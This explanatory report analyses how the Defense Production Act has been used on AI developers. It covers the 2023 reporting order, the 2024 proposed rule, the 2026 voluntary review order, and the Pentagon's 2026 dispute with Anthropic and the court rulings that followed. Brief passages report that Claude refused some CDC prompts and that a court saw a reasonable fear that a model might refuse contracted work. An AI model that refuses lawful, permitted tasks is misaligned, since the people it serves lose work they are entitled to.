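In the months after the order, several prominent Republicans called the reporting requirement an unlawful use of the act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, later made the same objection in its comment on the proposed rule. It said that Congress wrote the act for emergencies and defense production, but that there was no emergency and the government was not trying to get anything produced.

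Section 705 covers information needed to administer the act. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) reads the act as a law for ensuring that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. AI was not in short supply, with more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. Mehra concludes that the reports would mainly have helped officials write future regulations, which is a job for Congress.

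Mehra adds that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political significance. Mehra also cites a 1990s case on a different law, in which an appeals court required a clear connection between a president's order and the purposes of the statute the order relied on.

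Mehra objects that the order rests on vague worries about bias, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content. Those worries appear in its opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 concerns the security of training and model weights, and the results of tests for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, subjects much closer to national defense.

Bullock replies that nothing in the text of the act limits section 705 to emergencies, purchases or one-time surveys. He also points to the act's broad definition of national defense and to its civilian uses under presidents of both parties. Answering a survey does not oblige a company to make, sell or change anything. Bullock accepts that critics could reasonably call the reports bad policy, but thinks they had a much weaker case that the reports were illegal.

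In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that it expected them to rely on more powerful models. It argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build these models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether a hostile country could steal or sabotage them. The government also had to prepare defense companies for enemies using similar models, according to BIS.

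The last reason is the hardest to justify under the act. Officials can learn a lot about public safety from a test result on biological weapons, but little about whether US industry can supply the military. BIS said such results would help it decide whether to invest in the defense industry, probably because the act can fund investment. For a general-purpose model, though, supply and safety are difficult to separate. The military cannot rely on a model that an enemy can easily manipulate, and the ability to find software flaws is useful for both defense and attack.

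The defenders had the better legal argument, at least for a single survey, because most uses of the act require no emergency. The critics had a stronger case against permanent reporting, because Congress had never debated whether to supervise AI developers, and a power to study an industry could gradually become a power to supervise it. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

The critics' alternatives could also have been more intrusive than the reports. Mehra thought a president could lawfully use the act to make companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order targeted specific foreign threats. Mehra also suggested requiring developers to train their models to counter enemy uses of AI, which would have given the government a say in the product. That requirement would have been closer than the reports were to what the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic under Title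 I in 2026.

### The January 2024 survey

The 90-day deadline fell on January 28, 2024. BIS sent its survey on January 26 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Before the end of the month, the White House said that agencies had used the act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report.

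Commerce started quickly compared with its usual assessments, which take a year or two, but sending a questionnaire is the easy part of an assessment. Commerce had few companies to contact and could easily identify them, and it did not have to find a supplier or wait for a factory, as HHS did with ventilators.

Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that by September 2024 Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published that October, says that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they had for this training.

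The government did not publish how many companies reported, their names or what they told it. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful the answers were. It is also unclear which models the test results covered, because no model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. Companies probably reported on smaller models, or else they had larger ones that they had not disclosed.

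The White House presented the survey as one of the main results of the order, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The BIS description is more accurate, because President Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis" and one questionnaire could only describe the industry as it was in early 2024.

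### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on September 9, 2024, and accepted comments until October 11. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to companies and other organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a foreign company training a model abroad. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them large technology companies.

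Suppose the rule had taken effect by early 2025, and a US developer planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on September 1 of that year.

1. The developer emails BIS by April 15, because the April notice has to include everything planned up to October 15.
2. BIS sends questions. If they arrive on May 1, the developer has 30 days, until May 31, to answer them.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the developer gets 14 days to correct them. If BIS wants something clarified, the developer has seven days to reply but can request an extension.
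4. The developer notifies BIS again every quarter for as long as it has reportable activities, on July 15, October 15, January 15 and April 15.
5. Once it has nothing more to report, it confirms this for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

The developer could start training on September 1 even if BIS still had questions, because the rule gave the agency no power to approve or delay a run. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to report. That would be little work for a company that could afford such a model.

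The topics would have been much the same as in President Biden's order, except that BIS could also have asked for other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that section 4.2 told it to collect this information, but the section has no such item. The rule also said that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The critics' worry about gradual expansion therefore had some basis, even if the new questions would still have concerned security.

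BIS also changed most of the thresholds:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Moved to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
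| Cluster location | A single data center | Anywhere, if linked by the network |

By excluding sparsity, BIS settled how to rate a chip and set the threshold at about 101,000 H100s, which narrowed the rule's coverage. Dropping the single-data-center requirement would have widened coverage to include clusters spread over several buildings. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so that a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. It did not say whether a company should add up separate runs on the same model. That could have mattered because the rule's definition of training included fine-tuning, the further training that developers do after the main run.

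The rule relied on the existing survey regulations for penalties. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* doubted that the rule would have much effect. A fine of $10,000 would not deter a large developer. The 289-day run described earlier uses about 69 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 each would cost nearly $140 million. A court order or prison for an executive is a more serious threat. Most large developers also wanted to stay on good terms with the government, which probably mattered more than the penalties.

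The developers whose comments Bullock describes wrote mostly about the burden of reporting and the risk of leaks or misuse. They did not object to compulsory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of every quarter, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

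Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue, so the companies' lack of resistance made a lawsuit unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the rule was lawful or wise, because the leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily and could absorb the cost of reporting more easily than smaller rivals. Still, the rule required little of a company already doing these tests, and it would have given officials early notice of much larger models. Under the voluntary promises, each company had decided what to share and when.

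Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed less than four weeks before the presidential election.

### What happened to the rule and the survey

President Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the repealing order as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many of President Biden's orders. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review agency actions under the old AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He was still citing that order in December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*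 (2025).

BIS had not finished the rule by then and appears to have abandoned it. There is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal notice. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the survey regulations, but the copy on the BIS website stops at 702.6. This is modest evidence, since that copy cites the act by an old numbering and may predate the proposal.

The quarterly reports therefore never began. The January 2024 survey seems to have been the only one, and the separate survey of biological models does not appear to have gone out. xAI released Grok-3 within a month of the revocation, so it had almost certainly trained most of the model while the order was in force. Grok-3 was the kind of model that President Biden wanted reports on, but the system for collecting them regularly was still a proposal when xAI released it.

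President Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not change section 705 or the 2012 delegation of that section's powers to Commerce, so the department kept most of the authority it had used. While those remain in force, a commerce secretary can send AI developers another survey without a new order from the president, provided it has a proper purpose under the act. A future survey would be more useful because more companies now train models at this scale.

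### The voluntary review order of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic showed a limited group of companies a model, Mythos, that could find software flaws quickly and on a large scale. President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed the signing over concerns that the order would hold back US companies. He signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Drafts had given the government 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final order reduced the period to 30 days.

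*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, never mentions the Defense Production Act. It cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. It gives several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

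Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes them as the 30 days before the later public release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

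| | Section 4.2 of the 2023 order | Executive Order 14409 of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | General presidential authority |
| Models covered | Above a set amount of training compute | Above a level of cyber capability set by the NSA |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, weights, tests and clusters | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | From the planning stage onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
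| If a company declines | Subpoena, fine or prison | No penalty |

Crowell & Moring argues that the 2026 order, though voluntary, goes further than President Biden's 2023 order because officials can examine the model instead of reading the company's own account of it. This is an advantage because a developer may miss a dangerous ability or describe it too favorably. But the government sees the model only after the company has trained it and is preparing to release it. Under the 2023 order, officials would have learned months earlier that a large model was coming, who would hold its weights and how well they were protected.

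Measuring capability also addresses a weakness of the compute threshold, which could miss a dangerous model that needed unusually little training. But a company has to bring its model to the government before anyone can apply the test. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2026 system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Under section 705, the government could at least have demanded the information.

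In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The Biden administration was using this voluntary testing alongside compulsory reports. The agreements are a closer precedent than the reports for President Trump's 2026 order, which expands voluntary testing.

How voluntary the review is in practice depends partly on the government's other actions. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to offer its next model for review could reasonably conclude that officials might intervene either way.

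## The 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. President Biden's 2023 order had only required AI developers to report information, but forcing a company to change the terms on which it sold its product would probably have required the compulsory powers in Title I. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and Hegseth never issued an order under the act. He instead declared the company a security risk, and the military began removing its products.

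### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that both sides accepted. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

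In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, made this demand a general policy on January 9. In a memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

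Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove vital, and said the Pentagon had turned down his offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Because some of the surveillance he feared was legal, a promise to stay within the law did not answer his concern.

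The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*, a news report, quotes a senior official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception". The official denied that the dispute had anything to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. The best version of the argument comes from two critics of the Pentagon, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), who accept in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that a supplier able to restrict how the military uses its product during an operation creates a single point of failure, whatever its intentions.

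That is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, since the Pentagon had agreed to the limits the previous summer. Anthropic also said the limits had not affected a single government mission, although a few months of smooth operation could not show what would happen in a larger war.

### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Michigan Public (2026)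 reported that officials planned to keep using the company's tools whether it agreed or not. The deadline came more than four months before the date Hegseth had set for changing the department's AI contracts.

Amodei refused on February 26. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The threats are hard to reconcile under the supply chain risk law that Hegseth used, section 3252 of Title 10. That law concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software. The threats would be compatible if "risk" had only its everyday meaning, since a buyer can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

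On Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation in a post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026). He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said that the military must have unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. The military would have six months to switch to other products.

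Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic replied that the law covered only contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work. The formal letter arrived on March 4, and Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it was closer to Anthropic's position. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, with the two limits still in place.

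Officials did not publicly explain why they chose the designation over the act. One likely reason is that section 3252 let Hegseth designate Anthropic without notice or a chance to respond, and it limits court review. An order under the act would also have kept Anthropic as a paid supplier, which was hard to reconcile with the president's claim that the government did not need Claude. A federal judge later concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, and an order to keep selling Claude would have served that purpose less well.

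Warren and Kim, two Democrats with senior roles on the Senate committee that oversees the act, criticized the threat. They said in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their warning that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong act if he used it against American companies. Limits on Title I also came up when Congress tried to rewrite the law.

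Some Republicans had called President Biden's reporting requirement overreach. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that the Title I threat was far more coercive. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) blamed the dispute partly on Congress, which had set no substantive rules for military AI. He thought Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military if the law had already covered surveillance and autonomous weapons.

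### What Title I could have required

Section 101 of the act (50 U.S.C. 4511) gives the president priority and allocation powers. He can "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable. He can also allocate services as well as materials "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets a company reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms. The health rule has the same two grounds. Under the Commerce regulation, the department can override either ground.

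Hegseth did not say which power he would use or exactly what he would order. Three demands were possible, and the government's legal case gets weaker from the first to the third.

#### Priority access to the existing service

When Claude's servers are busy, a rated order could put military analysts' requests ahead of those from commercial customers. The government would have had a strong case for such an order, because this is what the priority power is for and agencies already use it for software and other computing services. The major questions doctrine, which critics had raised against the 2023 reporting order, would hardly apply to such a routine use, and faster service for one customer would raise little First Amendment concern.

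Anthropic could still have insisted on its regular terms of sale, including the two limits. The Pentagon would then have received faster access to a service it already had, with the dispute unresolved.

#### The same model without the contractual limits

Hegseth made this demand at the meeting, according to the account both sides accepted in court. The government could argue that it was asking for an existing product, because Claude would have the same weights and abilities and only the contract would change. Anthropic's inability to enforce the limits by technical means supports this view. So does its practice of giving military customers looser terms than commercial ones, which makes it harder to say that any one set of terms defines the product.

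Anthropic could argue that the conditions of use are part of the service, and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without these two limits. If so, the regulation would let it refuse an order for something it did not supply. It could also refuse because the Pentagon would not meet its regular terms. The second ground seems stronger because the Pentagon's terms had always included the two limits, even as other restrictions varied. But the Commerce Department could have overridden either ground.

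The government could also have invoked the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favors the government, though he cites Bullock's view that neither side was certain to win. There is a good case for a narrower reading. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide scarce metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian production. Claude was not scarce, and the Pentagon already had it. Setting conditions on who receives a good and how much they get also differs from rewriting the seller's license. There is so little past practice that a court could reasonably choose either reading.

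The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic somewhat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not let him impose tariffs. As Endrias and Rozenshtein describe the decision, three justices found no exception to the doctrine for national security laws and treated the lack of precedent as evidence against the president. Nobody seems to have used Title I before to remove a seller's limits on how its product is used. The government would reply that this act, unlike the import law, expressly authorizes it to compel companies to act.

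Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that the government was compelling it to speak, because a change in the contract would not alter Claude's answers. It could have argued that the order was retaliation for its public criticism. A court later accepted that argument against the supply chain designation, but the government would have had a better defense for an order that only required a service it needed.

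#### A retrained model

The government might also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain military tasks. Its best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. It could also distinguish such an order from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their existing powers, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, does contain a power to compel production.

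Anthropic would have had the better case, though. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does, so the regulation's exception for items a company does not supply fits it better. The major questions doctrine is also more of a problem for the government, because Congress has never clearly authorized officials to decide how a company designs an AI model.

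The First Amendment argument is stronger here too. If decisions about training resemble an editor's choices, the government would be forcing Anthropic to build a model that expresses values the company rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic choices about what content to show are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. No court has settled whether it covers training an AI model.

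In practice, an order also could not make Anthropic's engineers stay to do the work, just as one could not make the meatpackers' workers stay in 2020. If Amodei was right about Claude's weaknesses, an order could not make it reliable enough for autonomous weapons either.

The law firm Jones Walker described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign Claude's safety features. That goes further than the court record, in which Hegseth threatened to remove the restrictions on use. Removing those restrictions could still have led to a demand for a redesign. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version was built for national security work, but it too might have refused some lawful tasks after the contractual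 limits were gone.

### Whether the act can impose a new contract

The older question underlying these arguments is whether Title I lets the government impose a new contract at all. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, examined it in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). He concludes that the relevant sentence of the act clearly lets the government put existing contracts first, but is otherwise ambiguous.

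Two phrases in the act leave unclear whether the president can require a company to accept a new contract. The president can give priority to performance "under contracts or orders", which suggests that a contract already exists, and can require companies to accept "such contracts or orders". On a narrow reading, the second phrase refers to the first and covers only orders placed under existing contracts. On a broad reading, it includes any new contract that the president considers necessary for national defense.

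Federal agencies have preferred the broad reading. Baker found that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seemed to say on their websites that companies must accept new contracts, even for products they do not normally make. President Obama's 2012 order also referred to requiring companies to accept contracts. The Commerce regulation supports both readings, because it requires companies to accept rated orders but exempts items they do not supply.

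Rozenshtein cites Baker for the view that the text does not cover products a company does not ordinarily make. But Baker thinks the language can support either reading, and that if Congress wants to force companies to make unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

On the narrow reading, the Pentagon could have demanded faster performance of the 2025 agreement, which contained the two limits. On the broad reading, it could have written a new contract without them and ordered Anthropic to accept it, but the government would still have had to show that Anthropic already supplied Claude without the limits. The allocation power might have offered a way around both problems, which is probably why its vague language about conditions would have been so important in court.

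President Trump's 2020 order on General Motors (GM) seems like an obvious precedent, since he told the health secretary to make GM "accept" ventilator contracts. But the two companies were in almost opposite positions:

| | GM in 2020 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it already make the product? | No, it needed Ventec's design | Yes, though it disputed whether Claude without the limits was the same product |
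| Did it object to the work? | No, the disagreement was over price and speed | Yes, to two uses |
| What happened? | It signed a contract and delivered | It refused and the Pentagon stopped buying |

GM would have had a stronger case than Anthropic for refusing under the rule on unfamiliar products, because the Pentagon was asking Anthropic for a model that already existed. But GM had no reason to refuse, while Anthropic had a strong one. GM's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether the government can impose a contract on an unwilling company. Baker notes that officials seem to have settled such questions case by case during the pandemic.

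### The threat as leverage

The government may not need to win these arguments if companies give in first. Baker observed that officials can sometimes get what they want from a company because a power is available, without formally using it. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth did not have to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

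Anthropic rejected the demand within two days, despite the threat. The company had already given up most of its other restrictions during the earlier talks, so the threat did not cause those concessions.

Baker's example was the Biden administration's work with vaccine makers, but those companies wanted to produce vaccines, and the government was helping them get materials. 3M, which settled quickly in 2020, was also already willing to put federal orders first. Both cases left room to negotiate. There was much less room for compromise with Anthropic, which saw its two limits as part of the reason the company existed.

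The Pentagon also weakened its own threat when Hegseth told Anthropic in the same meeting that he had many other suppliers. Such a threat is most credible when the government badly needs a company's product and cannot get it elsewhere. Anthropic also had a reasonable legal response. Bullock thought the company would probably obey an order under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days.

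The threatened designation was more dangerous to Anthropic than an order under the act. Amazon and Google, which provide the computing power Anthropic depends on, are major Pentagon contractors. Losing them could have destroyed the company, while an order under the act would have left it with a paying customer. Since Anthropic refused even under threat of designation, the act alone was very unlikely to change its decision.

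Other AI companies may have reacted differently, but there is little evidence that the act influenced them. By February 25, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had done so for classified work. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement the day after Anthropic's designation. It said it had kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If pressure affected OpenAI's decision, Anthropic's designation seems a more likely cause than the act, since no order had been issued under it.

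### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in March over the president's ban and the supply chain designation. The Pentagon had excluded the company under two laws, section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so the dispute went to two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the president's ban |
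| April | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Ruled the section 3252 designation and the ban unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by 2 votes to 1 |

These rulings concern the designations and the ban. None of them decided how far Title I reaches, because the government never used it against Anthropic.

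CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported Judge Rita Lin's March injunction. In April, the appeals court declined to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war.

Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She treated Hegseth's threat to use the act as evidence against him, because it implied that the company was essential to national security. The Pentagon had also continued contract talks after the designation and told Anthropic, "we are very close here". By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

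In September, the appeals court majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin had found that Anthropic could not access a model the military was already using, but the company would still train future versions, so her finding does not completely answer the majority's concern. The same concern would apply to an order under the act. Officials can inspect a ventilator when it arrives, but they would find it much harder to check whether an unwilling developer had built a model as they wanted.

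The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In September the department said it had stopped using them. Lin's August ruling did not require the department to keep buying Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose its own AI supplier.

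Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the September decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

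## Congress, the 2025 lapse and the bill to rewrite the act

While Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over Title I, Congress had to decide how long the act should last and whether to narrow it. Most of the act has always been temporary, expiring on a set date unless Congress renews it. Each deadline gives members a chance to amend a law that otherwise leaves most decisions to the president.

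Congress had renewed the act at least 53 times by early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Renewals came about once every 17 months on average, but the intervals vary widely. The last two long renewals, in 2014 and 2018, added five and six years. Congress has let the powers lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the fall of 2025.

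### What stopped in October 2025

The 2018 renewal ran out on September 30, 2025, when most federal funding also expired and the government shut down. Agencies could no longer use the act to place new rated orders, allocate goods, make Title III investments or demand information from companies. Four sections are permanent and stayed in force:

- the ban on wage and price controls without approval from Congress
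- the protection from liability for companies that comply with orders
- the rules for voluntary agreements
- the reviews of foreign takeovers

The act's expiry clause preserves contracts and other obligations that agencies entered into before the lapse. A manufacturer with a rated contract from August 2025 therefore still had to deliver. It is less clear whether the manufacturer still had to put that contract ahead of other customers' orders, because the section that imposed that duty had lapsed. A company that kept giving priority to such a contract probably took little legal risk, since the act's protection from liability is permanent.

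The Pentagon could also use other laws. The 1990–91 lapse covered all of the fighting in the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush responded with Executive Order 12742, which used the Selective Service Act and other statutes to give military orders priority. The Selective Service Act still contained that power in 2025. The power covers supplies for the armed forces, so the lapse would have left a larger gap in federal authority during an epidemic or a major hurricane that October than during a military shortage.

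Congress restored the powers on November 12, in the law that ended the shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026. In December the annual defense authorization act extended them to September 30, 2026.

### The extension to December 11, 2026

The next renewal was even shorter. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record on govinfo, moves the Defense Production Act's expiration date from September 30, 2026, to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump signed it the next day, four weeks before the earlier expiration date, so there was no second lapse.

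| Law | Signed | New sunset date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap that ended the shutdown | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

In early December 2026 the powers were therefore still in force but due to expire within days, on the same date as government funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not finished its spending bills and that senators expected another stopgap into February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested March 31. A new stopgap would extend the act only if Congress included another clause like section 2004.

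A short extension gives Congress more time to work on amendments, but it makes the act harder to use for slow projects. President Trump signed his October petroleum determination (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*) seven weeks before the powers were due to end. The Energy Department was still choosing which refineries to fund. It could carry on with contracts it signed by December 11, but it would need another extension to sign new ones under the act after that. For two months of a munitions shortage, the Pentagon had its priority powers, but the September law barred it from using its stopgap funding to start new production or raise production rates, with some exceptions.

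### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a long renewal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, which would extend the powers to September 30, 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0. The bill history in wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* dates that vote to March 4 and the formal report to April 15, while the Congressional Research Service gives April 15 for both.

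No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June, Davidson proposed adding his bill to the next defense authorization act, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The September stopgap changed only the Defense Production Act's sunset date, and Davidson's bill does not appear to have become law since.

Title III would change the most:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
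|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding for purchases and subsidies | The president | The head of an agency with powers under the act |
| Waiver of the finding in an emergency | Yes | No |
| Large purchases and subsidies | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless waived | Written notice to Congress above $100 million |
| Uncommitted money the fund can carry over | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Manager of the fund | Defense secretary | Treasury secretary |

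Agency heads would consult the executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that now mainly reports on Title I, when making their findings. Congress told the president to appoint an executive director in 2009, but no president ever did, and Congress later dropped the requirement. The bill would avoid another vacancy by giving the job to the White House budget director.

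These changes would probably save time in ordinary years, because presidential determinations are slow to obtain, but they could cause delays in an emergency. When the Pentagon paid Puritan to expand swab production in April 2020, the president could waive the usual findings. Under the bill, the defense secretary would have had to make those findings for swabs. They would have been easy to justify at the time, and a determined official could have made them in a day or two.

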